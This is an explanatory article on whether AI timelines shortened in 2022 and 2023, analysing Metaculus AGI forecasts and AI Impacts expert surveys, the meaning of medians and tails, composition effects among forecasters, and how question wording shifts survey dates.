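# Did AI timelines shorten in 2022 and 2023, and how should forecasters respond to rapid shifts?

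## What is an AI timeline, and when has it shortened?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Companies, governments and researchers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare. During 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, several well-known timelines moved years earlier, while others hardly moved. "Timelines got shorter" can mean that forecasters changed their minds about the technology or only that another year passed, which makes it harder to tell what changed and how forecasters should respond to such rapid shifts.

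### A spread of dates, and the numbers that stand for it

Someone who claims to have "a two-year timeline" is summarizing a probability distribution over the dates when the milestone might arrive, including some chance that it never does. Most people who quote a single figure mean the median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. They probably don't mean the average because, as the short note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, the average is undefined for anyone who gives even a small chance to the milestone never arriving.

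A median gives little information about the width or shape of a forecast. In one snapshot of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median was November 2027. The middle half of the probability ran from December 2025 to June 2032, or from less than two years before the median to more than four years after it, and 1.8% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200. Forecasters usually report the early tail, the part of the distribution in the near years, as a 10% date or as the chance of arrival by some fixed year. This tail may matter more than the median to anyone whose preparations would take a decade.

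There is also the mode, the single most likely year, and confusing it with the median has led to false news reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The Guardian, the Independent and others later reported that the group's members had pushed back their predictions. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, these reports compared its old modal year, 2027, with output from a new model run with median settings. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, did move his median later over those months, but from 2028, so the comparison with 2027 overstated the change.

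### What is supposed to arrive

Every AI timeline needs a milestone, and the popular ones differ a great deal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people can argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Forecasters respond by writing their own tests. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, required computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of paying a human.

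Metaculus users have been forecasting something much easier. An older copy of the platform's question carries the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*; the current title has "weakly general AI" instead. The older text lists four feats for one unified system:

- passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person;
- scoring at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
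- reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages;
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily manage all four. A system could pass and still be unable to do most jobs, so a headline that quotes this forecast as a date for "AGI" overstates what the forecasters predicted.

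Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition includes no particular test of skill, and a system might be capable enough to have that effect years before it showed up in the economy.

Two further milestones come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, the survey told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a surgeon's work counts as automatable once a machine could do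 it, even if no hospital uses one. Respondents in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, even though the two milestones look nearly identical, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. This gap is a good reason not to compare dates across differently worded questions.

### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys collect many people's answers to the same questions at one moment. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent who got a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The date at which the averaged curve reaches 50% may differ from a typical respondent's 50% date.

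Forecasting platforms collect predictions continuously. On Metaculus, users enter a probability distribution, change it whenever they like and earn points for accuracy. The site combines their entries into a "community prediction". Readers can therefore follow a forecast week by week, though the forecasters may differ from month to month.

The remaining forecasts come from individuals and the models they build. The best-known model of the early 2020s was the biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark forecast of its time and gives its headline date as the 2050s. Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy,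 based his forecast on how long other ambitious technologies had taken and how much effort had gone into AI since 1956, and almost entirely ignored how AI works. He estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, so his forecast has no median date this century.

Forecasters' own timelines can differ from those their models produce. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported in January 2026 that his own median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his median for AI on the level of top human experts was a year and a half earlier. The group revises its forecasts on a schedule, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a better evidence base and "slightly shorter" timelines.

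### Three meanings of "shortened"

People who say a timeline shortened may mean that the median date moved earlier, say from 2060 to 2050. They may also mean that the probability of arrival by a fixed near date rose, say from 10% to 20% by 2036, or that fewer years remain between today and the median.

The 50% and 10% dates can move in opposite directions. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that respondents as a group gave earlier 50% dates than in 2016 but later 10% dates. Timelines therefore shortened if judged by the median alone, though someone planning for the next ten years could reasonably say they lengthened.

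A forecast given in years remaining must be counted from the date it was made. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. Someone who repeats "13 years" in 2026 moves Cotra's date to 2039 without saying so. The number of years remaining also falls as time passes, even if the forecaster's view stays the same. A timeline shortens when probability shifts towards earlier dates, whether the shift appears in the median or in the early tail.

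The phrase "short-term forecasts" can also mean two things: forecasts of modest milestones that should arrive soon, or the probability that AGI itself arrives soon. The 2023 ESPAI contains both. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch, or write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. They also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The milestone forecasts can be checked within a few years, and there are dozens of them, enough to reveal a pattern of over- or underestimation. The 10% forecast is much harder to judge, because respondents already thought 2027 would most likely end without HLMI. Being surprised by a run of modest milestones may be a good reason to raise the near-term probability of AGI, but that inference needs an argument.

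### What the median does when nothing happens

A forecaster's median date for AGI can also move later without any news. Suppose that at the start of 2022 a forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after about 34 years, so the median date is 2056. If 2022 passes with no AGI and no relevant news, the yearly chance is still 2% and the median is still about 34 years away, but the median date is now 2057. The forecaster can keep saying "about 34 years" indefinitely without being inconsistent.

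Another forecaster is sure that AGI will come between 2022 and 2082 and thinks every moment in that span equally likely. The median is 2052. After a year without AGI, the possible dates run from 2023 to 2082, and the median moves to 2052.5. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out the mathematics of this kind of waiting. When arrival is certain, the chance for the next interval is one divided by the number of intervals left, so here it rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 59. When arrival is uncertain, each empty interval lowers the chance that the event will ever come but raises the chance that it will come in the next interval, and many people find these two changes hard to reconcile. If a person is 80% sure that a letter is in one of eight desk drawers and finds the first four empty, then by the paper's formulas that person should be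 only 67% sure that the letter is in the desk, but the chance for the next drawer has risen from 10% to about 17%.

A forecaster may also be unsure what the yearly chance is. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's model of this situation as a series of yearly trials with a constant but unknown chance of success, so each failure is some evidence that the chance is low. The simplest treatment, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a chance of 1/(*N* + 2) for the next year after *N* failures. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2021, which gives 1 in 67, or 1.5%. The rule puts the median *N* + 1 years ahead, so each year without success moves the median date two years later, one because the calendar has advanced and one because the forecaster has become more pessimistic. Davidson rejected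 Laplace's rule for AGI because it would have implied a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. But in the calendar-year version of his own model, which starts from a chance of about 1 in 300, the median date moves later at the same rate.

The figures below show how one uneventful year changes each outlook, from the start of 2022 ("before") to the start of 2023 ("after").

| Outlook | Median date, before and after | Years remaining, before and after | Chance of arrival by the start of 2036, before and after |
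|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% a year | 2056, 2057 | 34, 34 | 24.6%, 23.1% |
| Equally likely at any time from 2022 to 2082 | 2052, 2052.5 | 30, 29.5 | 23.3%, 22.0% |
| Constant but unknown chance (Laplace's rule) | 2088, 2090 | 66, 67 | 17.5%, 16.3% |

After the quiet year, the forecaster with the 2082 limit has fewer years remaining, but a later median date and a lower chance of AGI by 2036. The forecasts are consistent even though the figures in the last column fall, because each fall balances the small chance that AGI would have arrived during the year and raised the figure to 100%.

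How far the median drifts after a quiet year depends on how much probability the forecaster had placed on that year and how much lies in each year around the median. The quiet year eliminates the probability placed on it, so the median must move later, past half that amount, to split the remainder evenly again. In the constant 2% case, the loss is 2%, so the median must pass over 1%. Each year around 2056 holds about 1%, so the median moves one year. Under Laplace's rule, probability is spread more thinly around the median, so the median moves further. If a forecaster had given 2022 no chance, the median should not move.

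A median date that stays put can therefore already reflect some evidence of faster progress. If the constant-rate forecaster still gives 2056 after ten quiet years, their yearly chance has risen from 2% to about 2.8%. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, for example, was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. If 2027 means mid-2027, the time remaining fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. On a constant-rate reading, his yearly chance rose from 14% to 24%. That reading may be wrong for him. He may have given 2023 and 2024 little chance from the start, in which case two quiet years were little evidence and he had no reason to change his median.

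## How much did the Metaculus forecasts move?

Metaculus has kept its two main AGI questions open since 2020, so its record is the nearest thing to a continuous measurement of how timelines changed. Between early 2022 and the spring of 2023, the median for weakly general AI moved about 17 years earlier, and the median for a more demanding milestone moved about 26 years earlier. Both have since moved slightly later. It is hard to tell how much of the shift toward earlier dates came from people changing their minds, because the number of forecasters on the weakly general AI question more than doubled while its median was moving earlier.

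### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and anyone who signs up can contribute. Metaculus designed it to respond to big changes in opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers. A forecast stands until its author replaces or withdraws it. By default, the site leaves out forecasts by bots. It also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't bias later ones.

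Metaculus explains withdrawals with an example that also shows a weakness of any such median, which is that it can move even when nobody changes their mind. Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the community prediction falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%. The total drop over the example's five days is 20 points, all of it caused by Cedar joining and Bailey leaving.

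Weighting by recency makes the aggregate forecast more sensitive to the most recent forecasters. A rule of thumb for Metaculus in the early 2020s was that about √*n* new forecasts could substantially move the aggregate on a question with *n* existing forecasters. For a question with 300 forecasters, that is about 17 new forecasts.

### The tests behind the two dates

Metaculus opened the easier question, number 3479, on 18 January 2020. It requires a single AI system to manage four tasks: a Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under the original text, the Turing test had to be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots, and the training data had to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. The system must be unified enough that it could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees in the game. A public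 demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

The harder question, number 5121, is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which keeps a copy of the page from February 2026, and another Longterm Wiki entry give its tests:

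- passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and can exchange text, images and audio with it;
- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- averaging at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions across many fields, known as MMLU;
- solving problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks, with its first answer to each.

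The harder question requires only that "at least some humans" can do each of its tasks, not that a typical college-educated person can. Only the harder question involves a robot.

### Which question stood at 2036?

The early record is confusing because the easier question's original title lacked the word "weakly". *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April 2022 that the forecast date for the first AGI had fallen six years, to 2036. Commenters on the post added that the same forecast had been 2032 in August and November 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021.

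These figures almost certainly belong to the easier question, not to question 5121, the general question that most people now mean by the Metaculus AGI forecast. Leong's question had 354 forecasters in April 2022. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) gives only 315 for the general question in November 2022, and a running count of forecasters should not fall. Ryan Carey, commenting on Leong's post, also described the four required tasks as "already almost solved". That would be an odd description of the general question, which requires a robot to build a model car.

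Other records of the easier question are consistent with this. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a Decoder news article from spring 2023, gives the forecast from about a year earlier as October 2042, six years later than Leong's 2036. The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who recalled that the forecast was 2033 in 2020, then drifted around the 2040s for a year or so, and had just "plummeted" back to 2033.

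The distinction changes the answer for the general question. The Decoder puts that question's median at mid-2057 in the spring of 2022. If the median had already been 2036 that April, it would have moved only a few years over the next twelve months. The 2057 figure comes from a single article, but it agrees with a line that one commenter fitted to the question's forecasts from 2022 onwards, which fell by 16 years per calendar year.

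### The record from 2020 to 2026

The table combines these reports with archived copies of the Metaculus pages, Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), and Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026. All dates are medians, and a dash means the source gives no figure for that question.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI (3479) | First general AI system (5121) | Source |
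|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August and November 2020 | 2032 | – | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Leong |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
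| November 2022 | – | 2040 | Roser |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over 2 years away | about 10 years away | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| By December 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
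| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus question list |

The size of the shortening for weakly general AI depends heavily on the starting date. The median moved about 21 years earlier between its peak in October 2021 and the spring of 2023, but only about six years earlier between November 2020 and the spring of 2023. Much of the sharp fall in April 2022 undid the rise of 2021, so Alexander warned his readers at the time not to exaggerate the fall's importance. The Decoder opens by claiming that this forecast moved 25 years in one year, but the article's own figures give about 17. The 25-year figure is the change since early 2020.

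The general question seems to have followed a similar path. Commenting on Leong's 2023 post, the AI writer Gwern saw an inverted V in a plot of its forecasts, with an upward drift through 2021 and a steep fall afterwards. Another commenter thought the same plot could show one very steep revision in early 2022 and then a fairly flat, noisy line. The median moved from 2040 to October 2031 between November 2022 and the following spring, which suggests that the fall lasted longer.

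The general median was only one year later in July 2026 than in the spring of 2023. It dipped to April 2030 in February 2025 but soon moved later again. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median moved two years later over the year to February 2026, while the stored copies show a move of three years. In a copy from no later than December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of arrival by July 2027. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the 25% date had moved to 2029.

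If the median date stays the same as years pass, forecasters have still changed their view somewhat. The median forecast put the general milestone about eight and a half years away in the spring of 2023 and a little over six years away in July 2026. If we treat the crowd as a single forecaster who expects the same chance of arrival every year, that chance rose from about 8% to 11%. The easier milestone went from about two and three-quarter years away to two, which by the same crude calculation raises the yearly chance from 22% to 28%. Its median date has slipped by more than two and a half years, but forecasters have continued to expect it fairly soon.

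### Was AGI ever 50 years away?

People often cite Metaculus for a much larger drop. 80,000 Hours writes in a caption that the "mean estimate" fell from 50 years to five in four years, and in the article's main text that the "median" was 50 years as recently as 2020. These are different statistics, and neither matches the dated record. A 50-year median in 2020 would be a date around 2070. The forecast on the easier question was 2050 early that year, 30 years away, and 2032 by November, 12 years away. The general question opened only in August. If its median drifted later through 2021 and was near 2057 early in 2022, it was probably less than 37 years away at the end of 2020.

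The 50-year figure that 80,000 Hours gives most likely comes from a slide in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), the annual research report of the investment firm ARK Invest, though this is inferred only from the matching number. The slide charts the expected wait for general AI as 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years, and marks events including the announcement of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of mid-2020. According to a note under the chart, ARK derived some of the values from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark". Any value from before late August 2020 must be one of these, because Metaculus had no forecast for the general AI question until then.

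ARK's later figures agree better with other reports. Its figure of 18 years at the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 2040, as Roser reported, and its figure of 34 years in the spring of 2022 gives 2056, close to The Decoder's mid-2057. The record supports the claim that the general median went from about 35 years away in early 2022 to between eight and ten years away a year later.

### New forecasters or changed minds?

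In the month to 12 April 2022, the number of people forecasting on the easier question rose from 284 to 354. Basil Halperin, who reported the figures in a comment on Leong's post, pointed out that the median could have fallen because existing forecasters moved their dates earlier or because newcomers with shorter timelines joined. In the second case, the fall might be "just" a composition effect, meaning that the group's median changed because its membership changed.

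Seventy newcomers could have shifted the median by several years, even if none of the original 284 forecasters changed their dates. If all the newcomers chose dates earlier than the old median and every forecast counted equally, the new median would be the 177th of 354 forecasts in date order. Seventy of the forecasts before it would be from newcomers, so it would fall at the 107th of the original 284, or around the 38th percentile. With the median twenty years away and wide disagreement among forecasters, a shift from the 50th percentile to the 38th could easily amount to six years. The extra weight on recent forecasts would move the median even earlier. Later that month, according to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, the date moved from November 2032 to February 2032 in less than sixteen hours.

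Halperin's reply to the objection was that newcomers have information too. When a new trader with a different opinion moves the price in a real-money market, nobody dismisses the move because the trader is new. There was no particular reason to think the 284 people forecasting in March 2022 represented informed opinion, so adding 70 more could have improved the forecast.

This reply supports the new level of the forecast more than the size of the change. If the newcomers had held short timelines for years but hadn't visited the site, the earlier median was later than people's actual views implied, and its fall corrected that without anyone learning anything about AI. Another commenter on Leong's post suspected that hype about new papers and panic on the forum LessWrong had sent people to the question, and could not tell a thoughtful update from "panic and following the crowd", particularly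 on a long-range question with no money at stake. Alexander similarly worried about an information cascade, in which members of a close-knit group adopt one another's views and then mistake the agreement for independent support.

The objection applies well beyond that month. By the spring of 2023 the easier question had 747 forecasters, according to The Decoder, so more than half of them had arrived after 12 April 2022. But the median does not always move earlier when more forecasters join. Their number roughly doubled again, to 1,523 in the Metaculus copy from no later than December 2024, while the median moved 21 months later. Newcomers may have sped up the median's drop in 2022, but an increase in numbers cannot explain it without some reason why people with short timelines joined then.

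An analyst could separate the two effects with timestamped individual forecasts. They could recompute the community prediction for 12 April using only the entries of the 284 people who had forecast by mid-March 2022, then compare it with the published one. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* describes a similar calculation that leaves out one user at a time. Even the full data wouldn't show how everyone's views changed, because forecasters who didn't come back in April might have changed their minds without recording it, and those who did come back may have been the ones with the most to revise. The only way to find out would be to ask the absent forecasters for a new date.

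*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post from April 2026, follows named individuals who had published at least two forecasts, which avoids the problem of changing membership. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of those who revised during 2025 moved them later. The comparison depends on a judgment that each person's definitions of AGI were similar enough, and the chart starts too late to explain April 2022. But it suggests that people changing their minds contributed to the later movements.

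### What the tests leave out

Even if forecasters did change their minds about these questions, they may not have changed their minds about AI that can do people's jobs. Carey raised this objection to the easier question in April 2022. In a comment on Leong's 2023 post, David Mathers made the related point that the tests are technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves, and that forecasters presume they correlate with the abilities people care about. A forecaster who noticed in 2022 that AI was close to solving Winograd schemas and SAT problems could have moved their date for question 3479 many years earlier without changing their date for a fully automated economy.

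That explanation is incomplete, because the forecast for the harder question moved more, even though language models were no closer to assembling a model car. The gap between the two medians shrank from about 15 years in early 2022 to about six in the spring of 2023. The forecasters evidently took the progress of 2022 as news about AI in general, although they may have been wrong to do so.

The harder question's definition also matches human work poorly. 80,000 Hours considers it too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so AI might take over remote jobs before any system can build the model Ferrari the question requires. The definition is also too lax, since it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas, and a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

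The crowd's record on AI questions is another reason to be cautious about the dates themselves. In a comment on Leong's 2023 post, Vasco Grilo compared Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One year before resolution, the community prediction scored 0.145 across 334 questions of all kinds but 0.254 on the 13 about AI, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Thirteen questions are too few to prove that the crowd is bad at forecasting AI, and they ran over months or years, while the AGI questions run over decades. Still, these scores give little reason to treat 2032 as more than a summary of what this crowd believes.

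## How much did surveyed AI researchers change their forecasts?

AI researchers also moved their dates earlier, though their dates started later than the Metaculus crowd's and moved less. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, authors at leading AI conferences as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 when surveyed in the summer of 2022. That date moved to 2047 by October 2023 and 2042 by December 2024. AI Impacts invites people by a fixed rule, so the survey is better evidence than Metaculus that opinion changed, but small differences in wording shift the answers by decades.

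### Whom AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at those two or at four more venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). The 2022 round ran from 12 June to 3 August and the 2023 round from 5 to 24 October. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds, but two rounds aren't enough to tell whether either release changed the answers.

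About 18,500 of the 2023 invitations reached a working address, and 15% of recipients took part. A trial had shown that a $50 reward increased replies, so Grace and colleagues offered it to everyone. They also kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the response rate as normal or high for such a large mailing, and cites another recent survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%.

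Each person answered only a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI), which is the "fixed-years" wording.

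Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. The group's "50% date" is the year in which the average of these curves reaches 50%.

The 50% date of an averaged forecast can move a lot when only a few people change their answers. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035 and 49 are certain that it won't arrive before 2100. The group's 50% date is then 2035 at the latest. If two of the 51 switch to the later view, the date jumps to 2100 or later. Real answers are less extreme, but the more a group disagrees, the more easily its 50% date moves.

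### What changed in fourteen months

The table gives the main changes that Grace and colleagues report between the two rounds.

| Forecast | 2022 round | 2023 round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

Some accounts give the first figure as 2059, which AI Impacts published in 2022 before small corrections to its code and data.

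The HLMI forecast changed abruptly. Between 2016 and 2022, its 50% date had moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Even that small change reflected some revision, since the date would have moved six years later if the estimated chance of HLMI arriving each year had stayed the same.

The year by which researchers gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance moved less steadily, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. More than half of the 48-year drop between 2022 and 2023 therefore reversed the earlier rise, and the 2023 date was only 20 years earlier than the 2016 date.

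Respondents also forecast when specific tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions, would be feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, the date with a 50% chance of feasibility moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier.

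Of the 18 tasks that can be compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 and three had earlier ones. This is partly an artefact, because AI Impacts kept every old task in the survey, including any that its researchers thought AI could already do. Respondents estimated the number of years until a task becomes feasible, so they couldn't give a date in the past, and any task that the 2016 group expected by 2020 had to get a later date in 2023.

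### Why the distant dates moved so much further

The three forecasts in the table moved earlier by very different numbers of years, but by nearly the same proportion of the time remaining. In 2022, the 50% date for HLMI was about 37 years away, and it moved earlier by about a third of that. FAOL was about 142 years away and moved 48 years earlier, also about a third. The 10% date for HLMI was about seven years away and moved two years earlier, slightly less than a third.

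Forecasts for the specific tasks moved less even as a proportion of the expected wait. A one-year shift cuts the wait by a third only if the task was three years away, and most of the tasks were further off than that. Researchers evidently revised their forecasts for distant milestones more than those for near ones.

The shape of the averaged curves further exaggerates the distant changes. Both 2023 curves are nearly flat after they pass 50%, so a small change in probability becomes a large change in years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843.

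A rough interpolation between those points suggests that the group's probability of HLMI by 2060 rose from 50% in 2022 to about 60% in 2023, and its probability of FAOL by 2164 rose from 50% to between 55% and 60%. At those dates, the 48-year shift for FAOL therefore reflects a smaller change in belief than the 13-year shift for HLMI. AI Impacts said in its summary of the results that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by "1-5 decades", which is correct about the dates but makes the researchers' change of mind sound larger than it was.

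A rise of ten percentage points in the chance of HLMI by 2060 is still a real revision, and an unusual one after six years of little change. But the data are consistent with many researchers becoming somewhat more confident and others hardly changing their minds. A planner who read that researchers had brought their forecast forward by 13 years might instead conclude that they had all seen something decisive.

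### Did opinion change, or the sample?

The 2022 and 2023 rounds sampled different people, so no one can trace individual revisions from one to the other. To test whether chance alone could explain the difference, Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers to the fixed-probabilities wording using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers before comparing averages. If the two populations had held the same views, a gap at least as large as the one for HLMI would have appeared about once in 10,000 times, and one at least as large as the gap for FAOL about once in 200.

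The test rules out chance variation in sampling, but not a change in who answered. The most obvious source of such a change is the addition of four publication venues in 2023. But Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

A change in where respondents studied could also have affected the forecast. In 2023, respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a larger share of them in the second round would have made the group's date earlier. But even replacing a sample that had none of them with one made up entirely of them would have moved the date by only about 11 years, less than the change that Grace and colleagues found. According to AI Impacts, people educated in Asia replied in 2023 at 84% of the overall rate, so full participation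 would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

ChatGPT's fame might have changed who replied. If enthusiasts became more willing to take part and sceptics less so, the average forecast would have moved even if nobody changed their mind. The 15% response rate makes this harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. An excess of optimists would make every round's date too early, but it would move the date earlier between rounds only if the excess grew.

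Answers to other questions give some reason to doubt that the 2023 survey drew a wave of enthusiasts, who would probably have given higher chances of rapid progress after HLMI. Asked whether AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent answered "about even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. The median probability of explosive progress within two years of HLMI stayed at 20%. The evidence is mixed, because the average probability that HLMI would turn out extremely badly for humanity fell from 14% to 9%, although the median stayed at 5%.

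Researchers' views on whether progress in their own fields was speeding up also changed little between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2022, 56% chose the second half, compared with 60% in 2023 and 67% in 2016. The typical respondent had worked in their area for five years, so one year of unusually fast progress might not have changed their answer. Still, the results suggest that the shift to earlier HLMI dates did not come from a widespread feeling that respondents' own areas had suddenly sped up.

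The likeliest explanation is that opinion among publishing researchers really did shift. Only a panel that questions the same people repeatedly could confirm it.

### Two wordings, 17 years apart

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings should give the same forecast, because both concern the same milestone and AI Impacts assigns them to respondents at random. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-years wording put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while those given the fixed-probabilities wording put it 17 years away, in 2040.

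The difference between the two question formats appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 data, the median respondent asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20. The median respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. Two similar groups of researchers therefore gave probabilities 20 percentage points apart for the same date.

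Fixed-years wording has produced later dates in every round that Grace and colleagues have analysed, and they don't know which wording is more accurate. They give the two equal weight, so the published 2047 combines two forecasts and may not match what either group of respondents thinks.

This effect is larger than the 13-year change between rounds, but AI Impacts used both wordings in both rounds, so the bias in each should largely cancel out when the rounds are compared. If the mix of wordings had differed between years, it would be much harder to conclude that timelines shortened.

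Grace and colleagues offer a stricter check. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 gave a shorter wait, 34 years, than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. The difference is small, about three years when expressed as dates, and more than one year of the fall in waiting time came from the calendar alone. But the comparison is biased against finding any shortening, because it sets only the group that gave later dates in 2023 against both groups in 2022. The significance test is better evidence because it compares people who saw the same wording.

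### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The wording of the milestone affects the forecasts even more. In 2023 researchers placed HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation, 69 years apart. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi summarized the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the contradictory answers. In the raw answers, the median respondent asked about HLMI in the fixed-years wording gave it a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it a 2% chance in that time.

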